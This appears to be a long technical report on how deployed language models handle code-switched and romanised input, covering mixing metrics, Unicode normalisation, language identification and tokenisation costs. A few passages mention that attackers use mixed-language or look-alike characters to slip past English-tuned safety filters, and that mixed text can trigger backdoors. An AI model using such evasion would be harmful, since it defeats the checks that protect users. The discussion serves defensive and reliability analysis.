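# Mixed-Language Input and the Reliability and Security of Deployed Language Models

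## Mixed-language input and the system that receives it

Code-switching means alternating between two or more languages within a conversation or sentence. In the 1940s and 1950s, linguists often considered it substandard speech. Since the 1980s, most have regarded it as a natural part of bilingual life, as Das and Gambäck recount in *Identifying Languages at the Word Level in Code-Mixed Indian Social Media Text* (2014). People now do much of it in writing, and some of that writing reaches products built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

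A customer in India might type "Mera payment fail ho gaya, refund kab milega" ("My payment failed, when will I get the refund?"), which mixes Hindi and English and is written entirely in Latin letters. A bilingual support worker would hardly notice the mix, but a deployed system passes the message through several separate programs before it answers, and engineers have built many such programs for one language at a time. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 327 studies, found that most language models still struggle with mixed input.

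### Languages, words and scripts

Some writers switch languages between sentences. A student in one of the Facebook groups that Das and Gambäck studied wrote "Fear cuts deeper than sword" and went on in Bengali, "bukta fete jachche" ("it seems my heart will blow up"). Another switched halfway through a sentence: "dakho sune 2mar kharap lagte pare but it is true that u r confused" ("you might feel bad hearing this, but it is true that you are confused"). A switch can even fall inside a word, as in "admirer der", an English noun with a Bengali plural ending. Some linguists reserve "code-switching" for switching between sentences and call switching within a sentence "code-mixing", but Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues note in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (2026) that people often use the two terms interchangeably.

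In a mixed sentence, one language usually supplies the grammar. Linguists call it the matrix language, and they call the language that supplies the inserted words the embedded language. In the payment message, Hindi is the matrix language. The verbs come last, and "mera" and "gaya" carry the masculine endings that Hindi grammar requires. The embedded language is English, which supplies "payment", "fail" and "refund". English is usually the embedded language, as it was in 85.6% of the mixed speech in *CS-YODAS* (2026), a collection mined automatically from recordings, although only about 70% of the collection's segments are correctly identified. Other languages can be embedded too. Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual*, quote a student in the Dutch Caribbean who described career plans in the local creole, Papiamentu, and finished with the Dutch words "beleid/onderwijs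 inspectie" ("policy/education inspection").

Borrowing makes it harder to tell whether input is mixed. A borrowed word has become part of the receiving language, and people use it even if they don't speak the language it came from. A patient's relative in India asked a hospital chatbot, "Agar operation ke baad pain ho raha hai, to kya karna hai?" ("If there is pain after the surgery, what should I do?"). "Operation" is now an everyday word in Hindi. "Pain" looks more like a switch into English, since Hindi speakers have the common word "dard". Das and Gambäck concede that nobody can say exactly where borrowing stops and mixing begins.

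Script varies independently of language. Romanised text uses Latin letters for a language normally written in another script. For example, "kya hua" ("what happened?") is romanised but entirely Hindi. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) reports that writers of Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Urdu often romanise when they mix in English, while writers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean typically keep their own script. Keeping it produces mixed-script text, which contains characters from more than one writing system.

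Two private messages from Singapore in Churina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), *Disentangling Codemixing in Chats*, show how little script reveals about language. "Nihao i just had dinner" opens with the Mandarin for "hello" but is entirely in Latin letters, so software that looked only at characters would miss the mix. The same software would flag "我想要脱离nus" ("I want to get away from NUS", a university), which has two scripts but arguably one language, because a name does not make a sentence mixed. Srivastava and Singh (2021), in *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text*, make the same point about names with "Tendulkar scored more centuries than Kohli in Delhi", which is plain English.

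### Who might have written it

Suppose a chatbot receives a request it ought to refuse, written with English nouns and Hindi verbs. The writer may be someone who types everything that way. The message may also be a test perturbation, an ordinary sentence that researchers altered to see whether the system's behaviour changes. Or the writer may have been refused in plain English and mixed the languages in the hope of getting past the refusal. The text can be identical in all three cases, and the system has little other evidence of the writer's intent.

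Bilingual people do not switch languages at random, but some tests use randomly mixed text, which matters when interpreting the results. Winata and colleagues made some of their test questions by telling a language model to replace words at random, switching at most 50% of the content. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), people did a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English, and they enjoyed it as long as the switching was predictable. When the bot switched randomly or produced phrases such as "la fork", which pairs the feminine Spanish article with a noun whose Spanish equivalent is masculine, they enjoyed the task less and completed it less successfully. If unnatural mixing also hinders people, a model's lower score on randomly mixed questions is only limited evidence of how it would handle a real customer's messages.

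Gupta and colleagues report that attackers can use mixed-language prompts to get around safeguards tuned on English. A related trick disguises individual characters by swapping letters for look-alikes from another alphabet. An operator could treat every mixed-language message as suspect, but most of the people refused as a result would be ordinary users.

### Two theories for making test sentences

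There isn't enough natural mixed-language text for testing and training, so researchers generate synthetic text. Two linguistic theories help them avoid producing phrases like "la fork".

In the Matrix Language Frame theory, associated with the linguist Carol Myers-Scotton, one language in a mixed sentence, the matrix language, sets the word order and grammatical endings, while the other, the embedded language, mostly supplies content words. For example, a researcher can keep the grammar of the Hindi sentence "Mera bhugtan vifal ho gaya" ("My payment failed") and replace "bhugtan" with "payment" and "vifal" with "fail". Hindi speakers can also use an English verb by adding "karna" ("do"), which takes the Hindi endings. Choudhary, Jindal and colleagues (2026) study this construction in *Do LLMs Model Human Linguistic Variation?*

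Shana Poplack's Equivalence Constraint (1980) favours neither language and allows a switch only where the word orders of both grammars line up. *Language Modeling for Code-Mixing* (Pratapa, Bhat and colleagues, 2018) turns the constraint into a procedure for generating mixed sentences. The procedure starts with a sentence and its translation, such as "She lives in a white house" and "Ella vive en una casa blanca". Software parses the English sentence into a tree of phrases, replaces each English word with the Spanish one, and reorders the branches where Spanish order differs, which here only means moving the adjective after the noun. The two sentences now share one tree, and the program can pick the English or the Spanish word at each leaf, provided that it finishes one phrase before starting the next.

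A labelling step then removes invalid combinations. Each word gets the label of its own language, and a phrase whose parts all share a label gets that label too. An item in a position that one language's word order forbids gets the other language's label. The program discards any sentence in which an item has both labels. "Ella lives in una casa blanca" is kept because English and Spanish both put the preposition before the noun phrase. "Ella lives en una casa white" is discarded because "white" is an English word placed after its noun, where only Spanish order allows it. Let the two grammars expand the same phrase as $U_1 \ldots U_n$ and $V_1 \ldots V_n$. A switch from $U_i$ to $V_{i+1}$ is legal only if every item in $U_1 \ldots U_i$ has its counterpart in $V_1 \ldots V_i$, so that the rest of the phrase neither omits nor repeats an item.

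Pratapa and colleagues found that a small language model predicted real Spanish-English tweets better after training that included sentences mixed according to a grammatical theory of code-switching, while randomly mixed sentences did not help. This is decent indirect evidence for the theory, but English and Spanish are an easy pair. The theory assumes that every rule in one grammar has a counterpart in the other, and the software flattens the parse tree where a counterpart is missing, which seldom happens with these two languages. Winata and colleagues, who needed Japanese and Toba Batak among other languages, dropped the parser and wrote the grammatical constraints into instructions for a language model. This method scales to many languages but doesn't guarantee that the output will satisfy the constraints. Native speakers rated the results as more natural when the non-English language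 supplied the grammar.

### Measuring the amount of mixing

The most popular measure is the Code-Mixing Index, which Das and Gambäck introduced in 2014:

$$\mathrm{CMI} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\max_i w_i}{n - u}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of words in language $i$, $n$ is the total number of tokens (in this setting, words and symbols), and $u$ is the number of tokens that belong to no particular language, such as names, abbreviations and emoticons. A message containing only such tokens scores zero. The payment message has 8 words, 5 Hindi and 3 English, so the index is $1 - 5/8 = 0.375$, or 37.5 on the original scale.

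That figure ignores how often the writer changes language. The Switch-Point Fraction, which Pratapa and colleagues define, covers this by dividing the number of switch points $P$ by the number of boundaries between words:

$$\mathrm{SPF} = \frac{P}{N - 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of words. The payment message switches after "Mera", after "fail", after "gaya" and after "refund". That makes 4 switches across 7 boundaries, or 4/7.

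Gambäck and Das (2016), in *Comparing the Level of Code-Switching in Corpora*, then revised the index to account for switch points, and later papers define it in different ways. Pratapa and colleagues, and then Winata and colleagues, add the number of switches to the count of minority-language words. Srivastava and Singh describe a weighted average of the two parts. *CMLFormer* (2025) leaves both weights unspecified. Definitions of the fraction also vary. In its text, *Multilingual Transfer Learning for Code-Switched Language and Speech Neural Modeling* (2021) defines the fraction by word boundaries, but its formula divides by words.

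| Measure | Working for the payment message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Index, words only (Das and Gambäck) | (8 − 5) / 8 | 0.375 |
| Index, switch points added (Pratapa and colleagues; Winata and colleagues) | (8 − 5 + 4) / 8 | 0.875 |
| Index, equal weights (Srivastava and Singh) | ½ × 3/8 + ½ × 4/8 | 0.4375 |
| Fraction, per word boundary (Pratapa and colleagues) | 4 / 7 | 0.571 |
| Fraction, per word (*Multilingual Transfer Learning*) | 4 / 8 | 0.5 |

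The same sentence can score 0.375 or 0.875 on the Code-Mixing Index, depending on whether the formula counts switch points as well as words. Winata and colleagues used the version with switch points in January 2026, while *AfriSwitch*, a set of 61 hours of African speech released in August 2026, uses the words-only version and reports its 78,333 switches separately. Scores from different papers may not be comparable unless the papers use the same version.

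Two studies use matching formulas, and their manufactured Spanish-English text switches languages at least twice as often as real tweets. Pratapa and colleagues measured a Switch-Point Fraction of about 0.105 in real tweets and 0.35 in sentences that their program generated. The questions of Winata and colleagues range from 0.26 to 0.42, depending on how they were made. People may mix languages more densely in chat than on Twitter, but a benchmark at this density looks more like a stress test than a sample of normal traffic.

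The measures also don't detect whether a sentence makes sense. Srivastava and Singh swapped "father" and "hospital" in the Hindi-English line "FATHER ab hospital mein hi rahenge" (roughly, "Father will stay in the hospital now"), and the resulting nonsense got the same scores as the original. Scores also depend on how borrowed words are classified. In the question about pain after an operation, the words-only index is 2/12 if "operation" counts as English and 1/12 if it counts as Hindi. Human raters can disagree widely too. When three bilingual raters scored sentences for mixing from 0 to 10, a wholly Hindi one containing "shadi kab karr rahe ho" ("when are you getting married") received 0, 1 and 9. The rater who gave it 9 may have been reacting to the Latin letters.

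### How often people mix

Sheth and colleagues cite an estimate that 43% of the world's people are bilingual and another 13% trilingual. Message logs are better evidence of who actually mixes languages, since these figures only count the people who could.

The largest private sample is from Singapore, where university students donated 355,641 WhatsApp and Telegram messages. Churina and colleagues put the share of mixed messages at 22% in their table and at over 30% in their text, while their breakdown by relationship averages about 18%. Around a fifth seems a fair estimate. Mixing was more common between people who talk daily (19% of messages) than in messages to acquaintances (7%). Das and Gambäck found a similar overall level, 21%, in the Bengali-English Facebook chat they analysed a decade earlier.

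People also mix languages when they write to institutions. *Prevalence of code mixing in semi-formal patient communication in low resource languages* (Obrocka, Gqaza and colleagues, 2019) examined 182,000 questions to MomConnect, the South African health department's helpdesk for pregnant women. About 10% were mixed, and native speakers who hand-labelled a random 400 found 11%. One woman asked, "why ningaphenduli if umuntu ebuza something" ("why don't you answer when a person asks something"). Romanisation can be far more common than mixing. *Script Gap* (2025) found that 83% of Hindi messages and 73% of Telugu messages in one Indian maternal health service were in Latin letters.

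The best direct evidence on current chatbots comes from a small study, which suggests that users rarely mix languages within a message. Between April and June 2026, Bush and colleagues had 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, most of whom regularly use three or four languages, hold two five-minute conversations with GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick. Only 13 of their 479 messages contained more than one language. The students switched languages between messages much more often. Depending on the topic and the model, 28% to 67% of them did so at least once.

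Several things may keep the first figure low. The bot always opened in English. Two thirds of the students named English as their usual language with AI, although 83% named Papiamentu, or its Aruban form Papiamento, as the one they use with friends. Students more familiar with AI switched less, and may have learned to adapt their writing to it. In an earlier experiment, *Do multilingual users prefer chat bots that code mix?*, multilingual users strongly preferred bots that could mix languages, so a low rate of mixing in the logs need not mean low demand.

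### One message through a deployed system

Software first processes the text of the payment message. It guesses the language, may convert the text to a single language or script (script normalisation), and cuts it into tokens, the units, often pieces of words, that a language model takes as input. A language detector that can return only one label has to choose Hindi or English, and either label will be wrong for some of the words. Companies sometimes add a translation step at this point. *Study of Encoder-Decoder Architectures for Code-Mix Search Query Translation* (Kulkarni, Chennabasavaraj and Garera, 2022) describes how the Indian retailer Flipkart translates millions of romanised Hindi-English queries before its search engine handles them.

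The next step is the safety filter, or guard model, a separate classifier that judges whether a request is harmful. Systems often check the reply as well. The order of the steps matters because if the filter receives the original message and the language model receives a translation, the filter's approval of the original doesn't guarantee that the translation is safe.

The language model then has to work out that the customer wants a date for the refund. It may need retrieval, a search of the company's documents for passages to base the answer on, but an English help page titled "How long do refunds take?" shares almost no words with "refund kab milega". The model may also need a tool, such as a function that looks up a transaction, and the tool will accept only certain values in certain fields.

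The system then has to choose a language and script for the reply. Bush and colleagues instructed their bots to answer entirely in the language of the user's latest message, but one student who wrote in Papiamentu got a reply in Spanish and demanded in English, "Speak Papiamentu!"

*HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (Gumma, Raghunath and Sitaram, 2024) describes a hospital service in urban India that took cataract patients' questions over WhatsApp, by voice or text. Software transcribed the speech, translated Indian languages into English, and retrieved the three most relevant passages from the hospital's documents. GPT-4 then drafted an answer, and a doctor checked it. In a system like this, a transcription or translation error affects every later step. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024) reports that in the logs of CataractBot, a similar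 service, 18.64% of Indian-language questions and 26.74% of spoken questions ended in "I don't know" because of limits in transcription and translation.

An earlier study of the same bot, *CataractBot* (2024), reports that the bot rejected three patients' messages in romanised Indian languages, with a notice that they seemed to be in the wrong language. Yet it correctly answered "agar opration k baad pain ho raha to kya karna", which combines Hindi grammar with the English word "pain" and a misspelt "operation". GPT-4 might well have handled the three rejected messages, but the translation step before it did not support them.

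Logging, the last stage, can lose the information needed to study failures. CataractBot's operators did not store audio, for privacy reasons, so they could not study the spoken failures afterwards. Labels can also lose information. Gumma and colleagues labelled each mixed or romanised question by its matrix language, so "Can I eat before the kanna operation?" (the Tamil word means "eye") was counted among the English questions, which made up 666 of the 749. An operator who tracks quality by such labels could see a good average score for English while users who mix languages get worse answers. This is silent degradation, a fall in quality that triggers no error message and leaves the average score looking normal.

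### Why reliability and security meet here

The consequences of a misreading depend on which component makes it. If retrieval or the language model misreads the message, the customer doesn't get a correct answer about the refund, which is a reliability failure. If the safety filter misreads it, a harmful request can get through, and anyone who notices can exploit the error on purpose, which makes it a security failure. Sheth and colleagues add that attackers can also use mixed text to trigger a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in a model. Fixing one kind of failure can worsen the other. A filter that blocks more mixed messages will stop some attacks but also turn away more of the people who write this way every day, and an operator who measures only the attacks will count the change as an improvement.

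## Identifying, normalising and tokenising mixed text

Unicode, the text standard behind nearly all current software, gives each character a number called a code point, but the same visible text can be encoded in more than one way. For example, "Ç" can be one code point, or a plain C followed by a separate cedilla. A program that compares the raw numbers treats the two as different, so a search for a customer's name can miss an identical-looking copy. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, says programs should treat such strings as equal, most easily by converting both to one agreed form (normalising them) before comparison.

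The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four normalisation forms. NFC and NFD only unify different encodings of the same character. NFC encodes "Ç" as a single code point, while NFD encodes it as "C" followed by a combining cedilla. NFKC and NFKD also erase many differences of appearance, such as by splitting the joined "ﬁ" into two letters and turning raised digits into ordinary ones. The Consortium warns against applying these two forms blindly to arbitrary text. They would turn a cell count of 10⁹ in a medical question into 109.

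None of the four Unicode normalisation forms changes plain unaccented Latin letters, so they would leave the romanised payment message, or any misspelling of it, unchanged. Script normalisation is therefore a separate task.

Some systems also strip invisible characters because people can use them to disguise text, but several languages need these characters. In one Persian word, an invisible "non-joiner" distinguishes "names of" from "a letter", and the usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains an invisible joiner.

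### Why blocking mixed scripts blocks ordinary users

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, 2026) gives rules for detecting mixed scripts and look-alike characters. It deals mainly with identifiers such as domain names, where a Cyrillic "а" in "paypal" could send someone to a fraudulent site.

The test for mixed scripts starts with the set of writing systems $A(c)$ in which each character $c$ can appear. It then takes the intersection of these sets over the whole string $s$:

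$$R(s) = \bigcap_{c \in s} A(c)$$

If $R(s)$ is empty, the string counts as mixed-script because no single writing system covers it. "Mera payment fail ho gaya" passes because it is all in Latin letters. "मेरा payment fail हो गया" contains the same words but fails, because Devanagari (the usual script of Hindi) and Latin have no writing system in common. Japanese combines three scripts but passes because the standard treats them as one system. The 2026 version also defines a system that combines Chinese characters with Latin letters, so the Singapore student's "我想要脱离nus" passes too. A Korean sentence with one English word in Latin letters fails.

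A chatbot that blocked every mixed-script message would thus reject a Hindi speaker who mixed scripts but answer another who asked the same question in one script. It would also reject Japanese and Korean speakers whenever they typed an English word in Latin letters. The standard has a looser setting that allows Latin alongside Japanese, Korean or Chinese, and a still looser one that allows Latin plus any one other widely used script except Cyrillic and Greek, which have many letters that resemble Latin ones. Even the loosest of these would reject a Russian message that included the word "iPhone" in Latin letters. The Unicode Consortium states that restricting characters in identifiers does not affect their use in general text, so applying these settings to chat messages falls outside their purpose.

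Blocking would also miss a word made up entirely of look-alikes from one other alphabet, because the word is single-script. To catch these words, the standard defines a "skeleton", which software produces by breaking characters into their parts, dropping invisible characters, and replacing each remaining character with a standard look-alike. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. This works for a domain registry, which can compare a new name with existing ones, but there is no such list for a chat message. The Consortium also notes that searching for possible look-alikes flags many legitimate strings. It warns against using skeletons for normalisation, which would turn "order 11" into "order ll" because the digit 1 becomes a lower-case L.

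Checking word by word would be more sensible, because two alphabets inside one English word are suspicious, while a change of script between words is normal in mixed writing. The check would still need exceptions for languages such as Chinese, which don't put spaces between words.

### One label for two languages

Many systems next try to identify the language. The usual tool is a small, fast classifier, often based on a design called FastText. It represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) derived from the word and the letter sequences in it, averages the vectors over the message, and compares the average with a vector for each language:

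$$P(l \mid w_1 \ldots w_T) = \frac{\exp(b_l \cdot e)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(b_{l'} \cdot e)}, \qquad e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(w_t)$$

Here $e(w_t)$ is the vector for word $t$, $T$ is the number of words and $b_l$ is the vector for language $l$. The probabilities must add up to 1, so if a message is half Hindi and half English, a higher probability for one language means a lower probability for the other.

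In *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026) tested GlotLID, a detector of this type that covers more than 2,000 languages, on 500 mixed and 500 monolingual sentences. When it returned one label per sentence, it was right for 98% of the monolingual sentences and 0% of the mixed ones, since one label can't name two languages. When it returned the two most likely languages, it named the correct pair for only 22% of the mixed sentences and gave every monolingual sentence a wrong second label. Accepting any language with a probability above 10% gave the right labels for 94% of monolingual sentences and 9% of mixed ones.

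Other detectors do no better. In *DIVERS-Bench*, Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) took the top two labels from each of five detectors on ten language pairs. The best result was for Basque and Spanish, with both languages correct in 16% of sentences. No detector reached 0.5% on English and Hindi. The detectors often found one of the two languages, with a strong bias towards dominant ones such as English. Ojo and colleagues did not test large language models, which may well do better but cost much more to run on every message.

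Labelling each word separately is difficult because a single word gives a classifier little information. Radoła and colleagues found that GlotLID assigned the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for whole sentences but only 0.31 for single words. It labelled the fragment "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. A similar detector that they trained on isolated words as well as sentences averaged 0.50 for single words and 0.96 for sentences.

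They used this detector to improve MaskLID, an existing method that finds one language at a time. One Turkish-English example begins "ya deadline gelmişti çok büyük bir crash olmuş" (roughly, "the deadline had come and there had been a huge crash"). MaskLID first labels the whole message Turkish. It then removes every word that has Turkish among its most likely languages, runs the detector on what remains, including "deadline" and "crash", and labels that English. It stops when too little text is left. With the new detector, MaskLID found the right languages in 39% of mixed sentences, up from 31%, and in 96% of monolingual ones, up from 69%. The gain was larger for monolingual sentences because the older version had often found a second language that wasn't there.

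Removing words in stages has a weakness: an early mistake affects everything after it. Radoła and colleagues therefore replaced the stages with one optimisation over the whole message. Leaving out some weights that rank the languages, it amounts to maximising

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{l,t} c_{l,t}\, y_{l,t} \;-\; P \sum_{l} u_l$$

where $c_{l,t}$ is the detector's score for word $t$ in language $l$, $y_{l,t}$ is 1 if the word gets that language and 0 otherwise, and $u_l$ is 1 if the language appears anywhere in the message. Each word can have at most one language. The penalty $P$ means that a language has to explain enough of the message to be worth including, so one odd word doesn't turn an English sentence into a Norwegian-English one. On several benchmarks, their changes raised accuracy by up to 100%.

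Some words can't be identified as one language or another in isolation. *EnTaCs* (2026), a study of Tamil-English writing, needed language labels for the words in 35,650 messages written in Latin letters. It reports that "mass" is spelled the same in English and romanised Tamil, and that human annotators could not always tell from the sentence which one the writer meant. Adding examples in Tamil script to the training data made the labelling worse, probably because the classifier learned to treat the script as the only sign of Tamil. A company with plenty of native-script data can't assume that it will help with romanised messages.

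### What a wrong label does

Ojo and colleagues list translation, speech recognition and content moderation among the uses of language identification. If a system that uses the label to choose its next step labels the payment message as English, it may skip translation and search the English help pages for "kab milega". If it labels the message as Hindi, it may send it to a translator that expects Devanagari, much as the hospital bot in India rejected patients' romanised questions as being in the wrong language. It could also choose a safety filter that its developers never trained on half of the words. Labelling each word would let the system translate only the Hindi part, or at least record that the message was mixed. But a correct list of the languages in the message is often enough to choose the next step, and it is easier to get than a correct label for every word.

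Wrong labels also affect models before deployment. Developers run language identification early when they collect text from the web, and Radoła and colleagues say its failures leave mixed text underrepresented in the training data of large language models. A deployed model may therefore have had less training on the same kind of writing that the detector processing its input mislabels.

### How a tokeniser learns its pieces

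A tokeniser is a program that cuts a message into tokens. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, builds its vocabulary of tokens from a large sample of text. It starts with single characters or bytes (the basic units of computer storage), counts every adjacent pair, and joins the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. In mostly English text, "n" and "t" might join early, then "me" and "nt", and after many more rounds "payment" may be a single token. The tokeniser then applies the same merges to each message in the order it learned them.

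A script that is rare in the sample gets few merges, so its words stay in small pieces. Its words can also start out as more pieces, because a Devanagari character, for example, takes three bytes while a Latin letter takes one. "Gandhi" is 6 bytes, and the same name in Devanagari, "गांधी", is 5 characters and 15 bytes. A tokeniser that worked on bytes and had learned no Devanagari merges would need 15 tokens for the Devanagari spelling and at most 6 for the Latin one.

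Real tokenisers have learned some merges, but the gap remains large. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) counted how many tokens well-known people's names take up in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They compared the Devanagari form with the customary Latin spelling and with the output of five automatic converters.

| Written form of the name | Average tokens per name |
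|---|---|
| Devanagari | 16.5 |
| Latin letters, automatic conversion | 7.7 to 10.4 |
| Latin letters, customary spelling | 5.7 |

The automatic conversions also use Latin letters, but they need up to 1.8 times as many tokens as the customary spellings. The converters produce unfamiliar strings, such as "iliyata" for "Eliot", which tokenisers split into more pieces. The same problem arises when people romanise Hindi, because they have no official spelling to follow. A less common spelling of a word may take three or four tokens when a popular one takes only one.

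Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, measured the effect across 111 languages by running the tokeniser of a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the same content in each. Hindi took over four times as many tokens as English, and Odia, another Indian language, took about ten times as many, although the Odia text had a similar number of characters. Script predicted the gap better than the amount of data available for a language did. The tokeniser also cut Odia and Burmese into smaller pieces than Māori and Amharic, even though the model officially supports the first two and not the others.

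The number of tokens per word varies a lot between companies' tokenisers. Darshana (2026), in *Separate Before You Compress*, measured it for three tokenisers on a test set of about 1.5 million sentences.

| Tokeniser | English | Hindi | Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o200k | 1.36 | 1.62 | 3.32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.38 | 1.72 | 3.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.45 | 2.79 | 5.58 |

A Hindi word takes about 19% more tokens than an English word with OpenAI's tokeniser, and nearly twice as many with DeepSeek's. The collection includes some mixed Hindi-English sentences, so the Hindi figures may be lower than they would be for Hindi alone. Even the better tokenisers split text in odd places. OpenAI's breaks "कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता" ("artificial intelligence") into seven pieces, one of which is a vowel sign detached from its consonant.

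### The Script Tax study

Providers usually charge by the token, and longer inputs take longer to process and use up more of the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. In *The Script Tax*, Dixit and Dixit (2026) tried to measure the full penalty by running the same sentences, in two writing systems they don't name, through mBERT and XLM-R. Words took 6.73 to 6.85 tokens in one writing system and 2.10 to 2.35 in the other. Dixit and Dixit describe this as sequences about 3.4 times as long, though their averages give a ratio between 2.9 and 3.3. Processing was 16.5 times slower in the writing system that needed more tokens, at 0.23 sentences per second compared with 3.8.

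They also measured how well the models predicted the text. They divided the total loss by the number of characters rather than tokens, because small fragments are easy to guess and can make a model's per-token score look good. By this measure, the finely cut version was 19.7% harder to predict for mBERT and 47.1% harder for XLM-R.

These numbers probably don't carry over to current chatbots. Both models date from before 2020, and both fill in blanks in a text rather than write replies. The slowdown is also larger than the token counts can explain. Attention, the part of the model that compares every token with every other, takes work that grows with the square of the length:

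$$\frac{\text{attention cost of the longer text}}{\text{attention cost of the shorter text}} \approx \left(\frac{L_{\text{long}}}{L_{\text{short}}}\right)^2$$

where $L$ is the length in tokens. A ratio of 3.4 gives 11.6, and the rest of the computation grows more slowly than that, so something else in the set-up must have contributed to the 16.5.

Dixit and Dixit's conversion between writing systems also raises doubts about their results. Converting sentences to the other system and back produced errors equal to 31% of the number of characters. An error rate that high suggests that some of the converted text was garbled, and garbled text is harder to predict in any script, though Dixit and Dixit take the rate as evidence that conversion noise doesn't dominate the results. Longer sequences still take more computation. For current models, the token counts from Mehta and colleagues and from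 Darshana are a better guide to the increase in length, which ranges from about a fifth more tokens to ten times as many.

### Adding pieces and respecting syllables

Retraining a large model with a fairer tokeniser is very expensive. A less drastic option is vocabulary expansion, which adds new tokens to an existing model. These are usually chosen by continuing byte-pair encoding on text in the target language and taking the most frequent ones. Mehta and colleagues instead looked for words that the model already puts together internally. They ran a word through the model, took the internal state at one of its tokens, and inserted that state into a second prompt for repeating a word. If the model wrote out the word, it evidently had a representation of the whole word despite receiving it in fragments. Each such word gets its own token, whose starting values come from the internal state.

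Their own method, FragMend, also adds parts of words to the vocabulary. For example, the tokeniser cuts the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la", and the model assembles "Lay" by its first layer and the full name by its fifth. Including parts like "Lay" yielded two to three times as many new pieces from the same text, and up to three times the token savings for low-resource languages such as Burmese. Compared with the method that adds only whole words, accuracy held steady for Hindi and Gujarati and fell slightly for Odia and Burmese. It fell consistently for languages that the model doesn't support, such as Amharic. Frequency-based expansion on a larger training set did much worse, and performance dropped by over 60% in some languages. Mehta and colleagues expanded the vocabulary for one language at a time, so their results don't show how an expanded model would handle a sentence that mixes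 two languages.

Darshana's design accounts for mixed text by first splitting a message wherever the script changes. Latin segments go to OpenAI's existing tokeniser. For Sinhala and Devanagari, spelling rules group the characters into whole syllables before the program merges syllables that often appear together, so tokens never split a syllable. This reduced Sinhala to 1.27 tokens per word, 62% fewer than with OpenAI's tokeniser, and Hindi to 1.18, 27% fewer. Nobody has yet trained and tested a language model on these tokens, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

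The design does not help with romanised text. In a test on 10,000 sentences of plain Latin characters, its token counts were identical to those of OpenAI's tokeniser. It would process the payment message, half of it Hindi, in the same way as an English one. Where most people type Hindi in Latin letters, a tokeniser that separates languages by script will miss most of the Hindi.

### Does tokenisation explain the errors?

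If models lose accuracy in other scripts because tokenisers split the text into smaller pieces, splitting it into larger pieces should restore the accuracy. Gopal and colleagues tested this with 601 pairs of names that belong to the same person, such as George Eliot and Mary Anne Evans. They asked models whether the two names refer to one person, changing only the script of the names. They also included pairs that belong to different people.

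Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari when the question was in Marathi, an Indian language written in Devanagari. It recognised 56.3% in Latin letters and 28.2% in Devanagari when the question was in English. It classified almost all the non-matching pairs correctly in every case, so its errors were mostly missed matches. In Devanagari, it did only slightly better on names of Indian origin than on foreign ones (9.4% against 8.3%), although Indian names presumably appear in that script more often.

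Fragmentation did affect the results. Gopal and colleagues gave the model single Devanagari names and checked whether its internal state was closest to that of the correct Latin name among 601 candidates. The correct name was closest for 41% of names with ten tokens or fewer, and for 17% of names with 21 or more. In the matching task, names with more extra tokens in Devanagari tended to gain more from a switch to Latin, but the correlation was weak (0.15, where 1 is a perfect relationship).

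Romanising the names automatically removed more than half of the extra tokens, but it produced no reliable improvement and often made the results worse. Using the customary Latin spellings restored performance fully. The failed conversions were often close to the right spelling, as with "naremdra modi" for "Narendra Modi", so familiar spelling seems to matter a good deal, apart from the number of tokens. Differences between models also suggest this. Google's Gemma-2-2b used an average of 9.3 tokens per Devanagari name, compared with Qwen's 16.5, but it still distinguished matching from non-matching pairs better in Latin letters.

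Gopal and colleagues also tried to predict which pairs a model would get right in Latin script but wrong in Devanagari. Predictions from surface features, such as token counts, scored 0.56 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the model's internal states raised the score to between 0.86 and 0.96. This is good evidence that token counts predict individual errors poorly. It is weaker evidence against tokenisation as a cause because, as Gopal and colleagues acknowledge, the internal states include any damage the tokeniser did earlier. The romanisation test doesn't isolate tokenisation either, because it changed both the spelling and the number of tokens. A cleaner experiment would keep the spelling fixed and vary only how the text is split into tokens.

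Much of the failure came from the model's threshold for answering "yes". In a second test, with 374 pairs in Malayalam script, Qwen recognised only 5.3% of the matches. Yet its score for "yes" was higher for a matching pair than for a non-matching one in 92.5% of comparisons, so the scores contained most of the information needed to tell them apart. For the Devanagari names, Gopal and colleagues added one constant to the "yes" score, which raised the average accuracy over matching and non-matching pairs from 52.5% to 87.9%. A simple program that compared only the spelling of the two names reached 93.3%, so the model's scores may partly reflect similar spelling rather than knowledge of who the people are.

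They also adjusted the model's internal states directly, which raised recognition of Devanagari matches under Marathi questions from 6.5% to 33.5% on names held back for testing. The same adjustment raised recognition in Latin letters from 34.0% to 62.9%, so the gap between the scripts did not close.

All five models in the study are open and fairly small, and matching names is a narrow task, so accuracy on whole questions in mixed language needs to be tested separately. Still, the results give operators a reason not to treat a lower token count as a sign of better answers. A bank that automatically romanised customers' names before matching them would pay for fewer tokens but might still fail to match the names correctly.

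## Answering questions asked in mixed language

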